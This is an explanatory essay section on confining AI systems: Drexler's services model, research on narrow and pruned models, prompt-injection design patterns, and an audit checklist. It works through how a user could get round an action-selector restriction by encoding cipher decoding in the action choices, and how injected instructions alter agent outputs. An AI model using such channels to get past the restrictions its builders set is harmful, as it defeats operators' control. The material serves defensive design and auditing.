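Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can provide advanced AI as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent that does everything. A self-driving car that holds conversations, for example, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. Developers can restrict each component from outside by limiting its size or the information it receives, training it on one kind of task, or returning it to a saved state so that it doesn't retain what it has seen. The last restriction resembles Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing between calls.

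This approach confines each component but not the collection. Drexler intends the services together to be as general as a single agent, and they include a service for developing new services. A user with access to that service can ask it for the missing function. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He supports the proposal with arguments from engineering practice but no experiments testing whether a component stays within its task.

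A component with a narrow task also needs a narrow model. Developers can now create a translation service by telling a general language model to translate. A user could ask it to translate from "Shifted", a language in which each letter stands for the one three places earlier in the alphabet, and the model would decode a cipher. A model that had learned only to translate French into English would probably produce nonsense.

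### Models trained or cut down for one task

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, studied how to build a model that is good at one thing without making it good at everything. They first tested whether a network can learn a narrow skill when trained only on that skill. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd number of 1s. In a harder task, it had to do the same for all 16 digits.

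Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the hard task. Another 40 were trained on the hard task alone, and none learned it, even after two billion examples. The researchers think the successful networks first computed the answers to the four smaller tasks and then combined them. They describe the test as fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. But when a skill depends on simpler ones, the builder has to teach those too, and a user may be able to combine them to do something else.

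Developers can also prune a general model, removing the parts that the chosen task doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of tasks. They pruned as much as they could while preserving the network's skill at one family, then trained it briefly on more examples. Some of its skill at the other family often came back. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero, the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning.

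Their experiment with a language model gives a builder less to rely on. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, to predict Python code, and then trained it further on Python. Given the same amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch or teaching one to imitate a larger model. But removing parts at random eventually worked about as well as choosing them carefully, so the method didn't find a separate set of Python parts to keep. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test what else the pruned models could do, so their results show that pruning can keep a skill, but not that it removed other skills or the ability to follow rules in the input.

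Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model's intelligence consists of many separate skills or comes from one unified method. If the skills are separate, a developer should be able to move a few of them into a smaller model. If there is one unified method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be hard to build. This matters for restrictions because, in the second case, a strong model for one task might also be able to follow a supplied procedure for another.

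Some narrow models clearly aren't interpreters. For example, a network might take a small picture of a handwritten digit, process it in a fixed number of steps and output a number from 0 to 9. A user has no practical way to describe a new task to it. But a model that writes Python well is narrow only in its subject. If the product or the user's own computer can run that code, the user has a universal machine again.

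### A model that may only choose

A builder who wants to keep a general model's understanding of language can limit what it is allowed to do with it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to do this. They are mainly concerned with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email. Four of the designs show how interpretation comes back as the model gets more freedom:

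| Design | What the model may do | What supplied text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Choose from a fixed list of actions | The choice |
| Map-reduce | Read each document separately and return, for example, yes or no | One yes or no per document |
| Plan-then-execute | Make a list of actions before reading any outside data | The plan, if the text comes from the user, and the content of the actions |
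| Code-then-execute | Write a program, which the system then runs | The program, if the text comes from the user, and the data it handles |

The action selector is the strictest design. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a shop's assistant can send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password or payment settings. The customer can type anything, the model picks an action, and the action's output is not returned to the model.

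This confines the output, but the system still contains an interpreter. A customer could supply a cipher's rule along with a message, and ask for the order link if the first decoded letter is between A and I, the password page if it is between J and R, and the payment page otherwise. Three such requests, each with three possible results, can distinguish 27 cases, which is enough to identify one letter, so a message of 100 letters would take about 300 requests. The model might not cooperate, and decoding the message by hand would be quicker. Still, the list of actions limits how much a user gets from each request, much as Lampson wanted to limit how much a bill could reveal. A builder can also limit the number of requests, or replace the general model with a small one trained only to sort messages into three groups.

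Plan-then-execute lets an assistant do more. Asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it first plans to read the calendar and then email that address. Instructions hidden in the calendar can't add another action, though they can change what the email says. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version that also checks the plan against fixed security rules before carrying it out. The design protects the user from other people's text, but the user's own request shapes the plan, so it does little against a user who supplies a forbidden procedure.

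Actions with blanks for the model to fill in cause a similar problem. If one permitted action is "send an email" and the model writes the body, the email can contain a decoded message. Permitting the action "run this program" removes nearly all of the restriction.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten kinds of product. They argue from how each system is built, which is the right kind of evidence for claiming that an action is impossible. They doubt that anyone can give reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents based on current language models, and they accept that their designs prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks. That restriction may matter little for a shop's assistant, but a programming assistant limited to three fixed actions would be almost useless.

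### An order for auditing a system

Someone who has to judge whether a product can run supplied procedures can check these points in order:

1. **Inputs.** List every way that text or files can enter, including documents, search results and the names of files. For each one, ask whether its content can change which steps the system takes or only which data it uses. A short menu on the screen proves little if the same service also accepts free text from other software.
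2. **Memory.** Find out what the system keeps between steps and between requests, and whether it can read its own earlier output. Include saved conversations, files and anything that users can copy out and paste back. Note the size of each store, because even a small one may hold enough working for a short procedure.
3. **Repetition.** Find out what limits the number of steps in one request and the number of requests from one user. Then estimate how many steps the forbidden function needs. A limit of 10,000 steps won't prevent a task that takes 100.
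4. **Tools.** For every tool that the system can call, go through the first three points again, following Lampson's rule about called programs. Look especially for anything that runs code, evaluates formulas, fills in templates or passes a request to another general model.
5. **Combinations of permitted functions.** Check whether any permitted function already does the forbidden task under another name, as translation did with the cipher. Then try passing the output of one function to another. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* describes attacks that build a complete programming language out of calls to a computer's own standard functions, each of which does one useful job.

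Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so an auditor should expect to miss some. The audit also applies only to the version tested. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* long listed CSS, the language that styles web pages, as universal only if someone kept clicking the mouse. As of February 2026, CSS apparently no longer needs the clicks in the Chrome browser.
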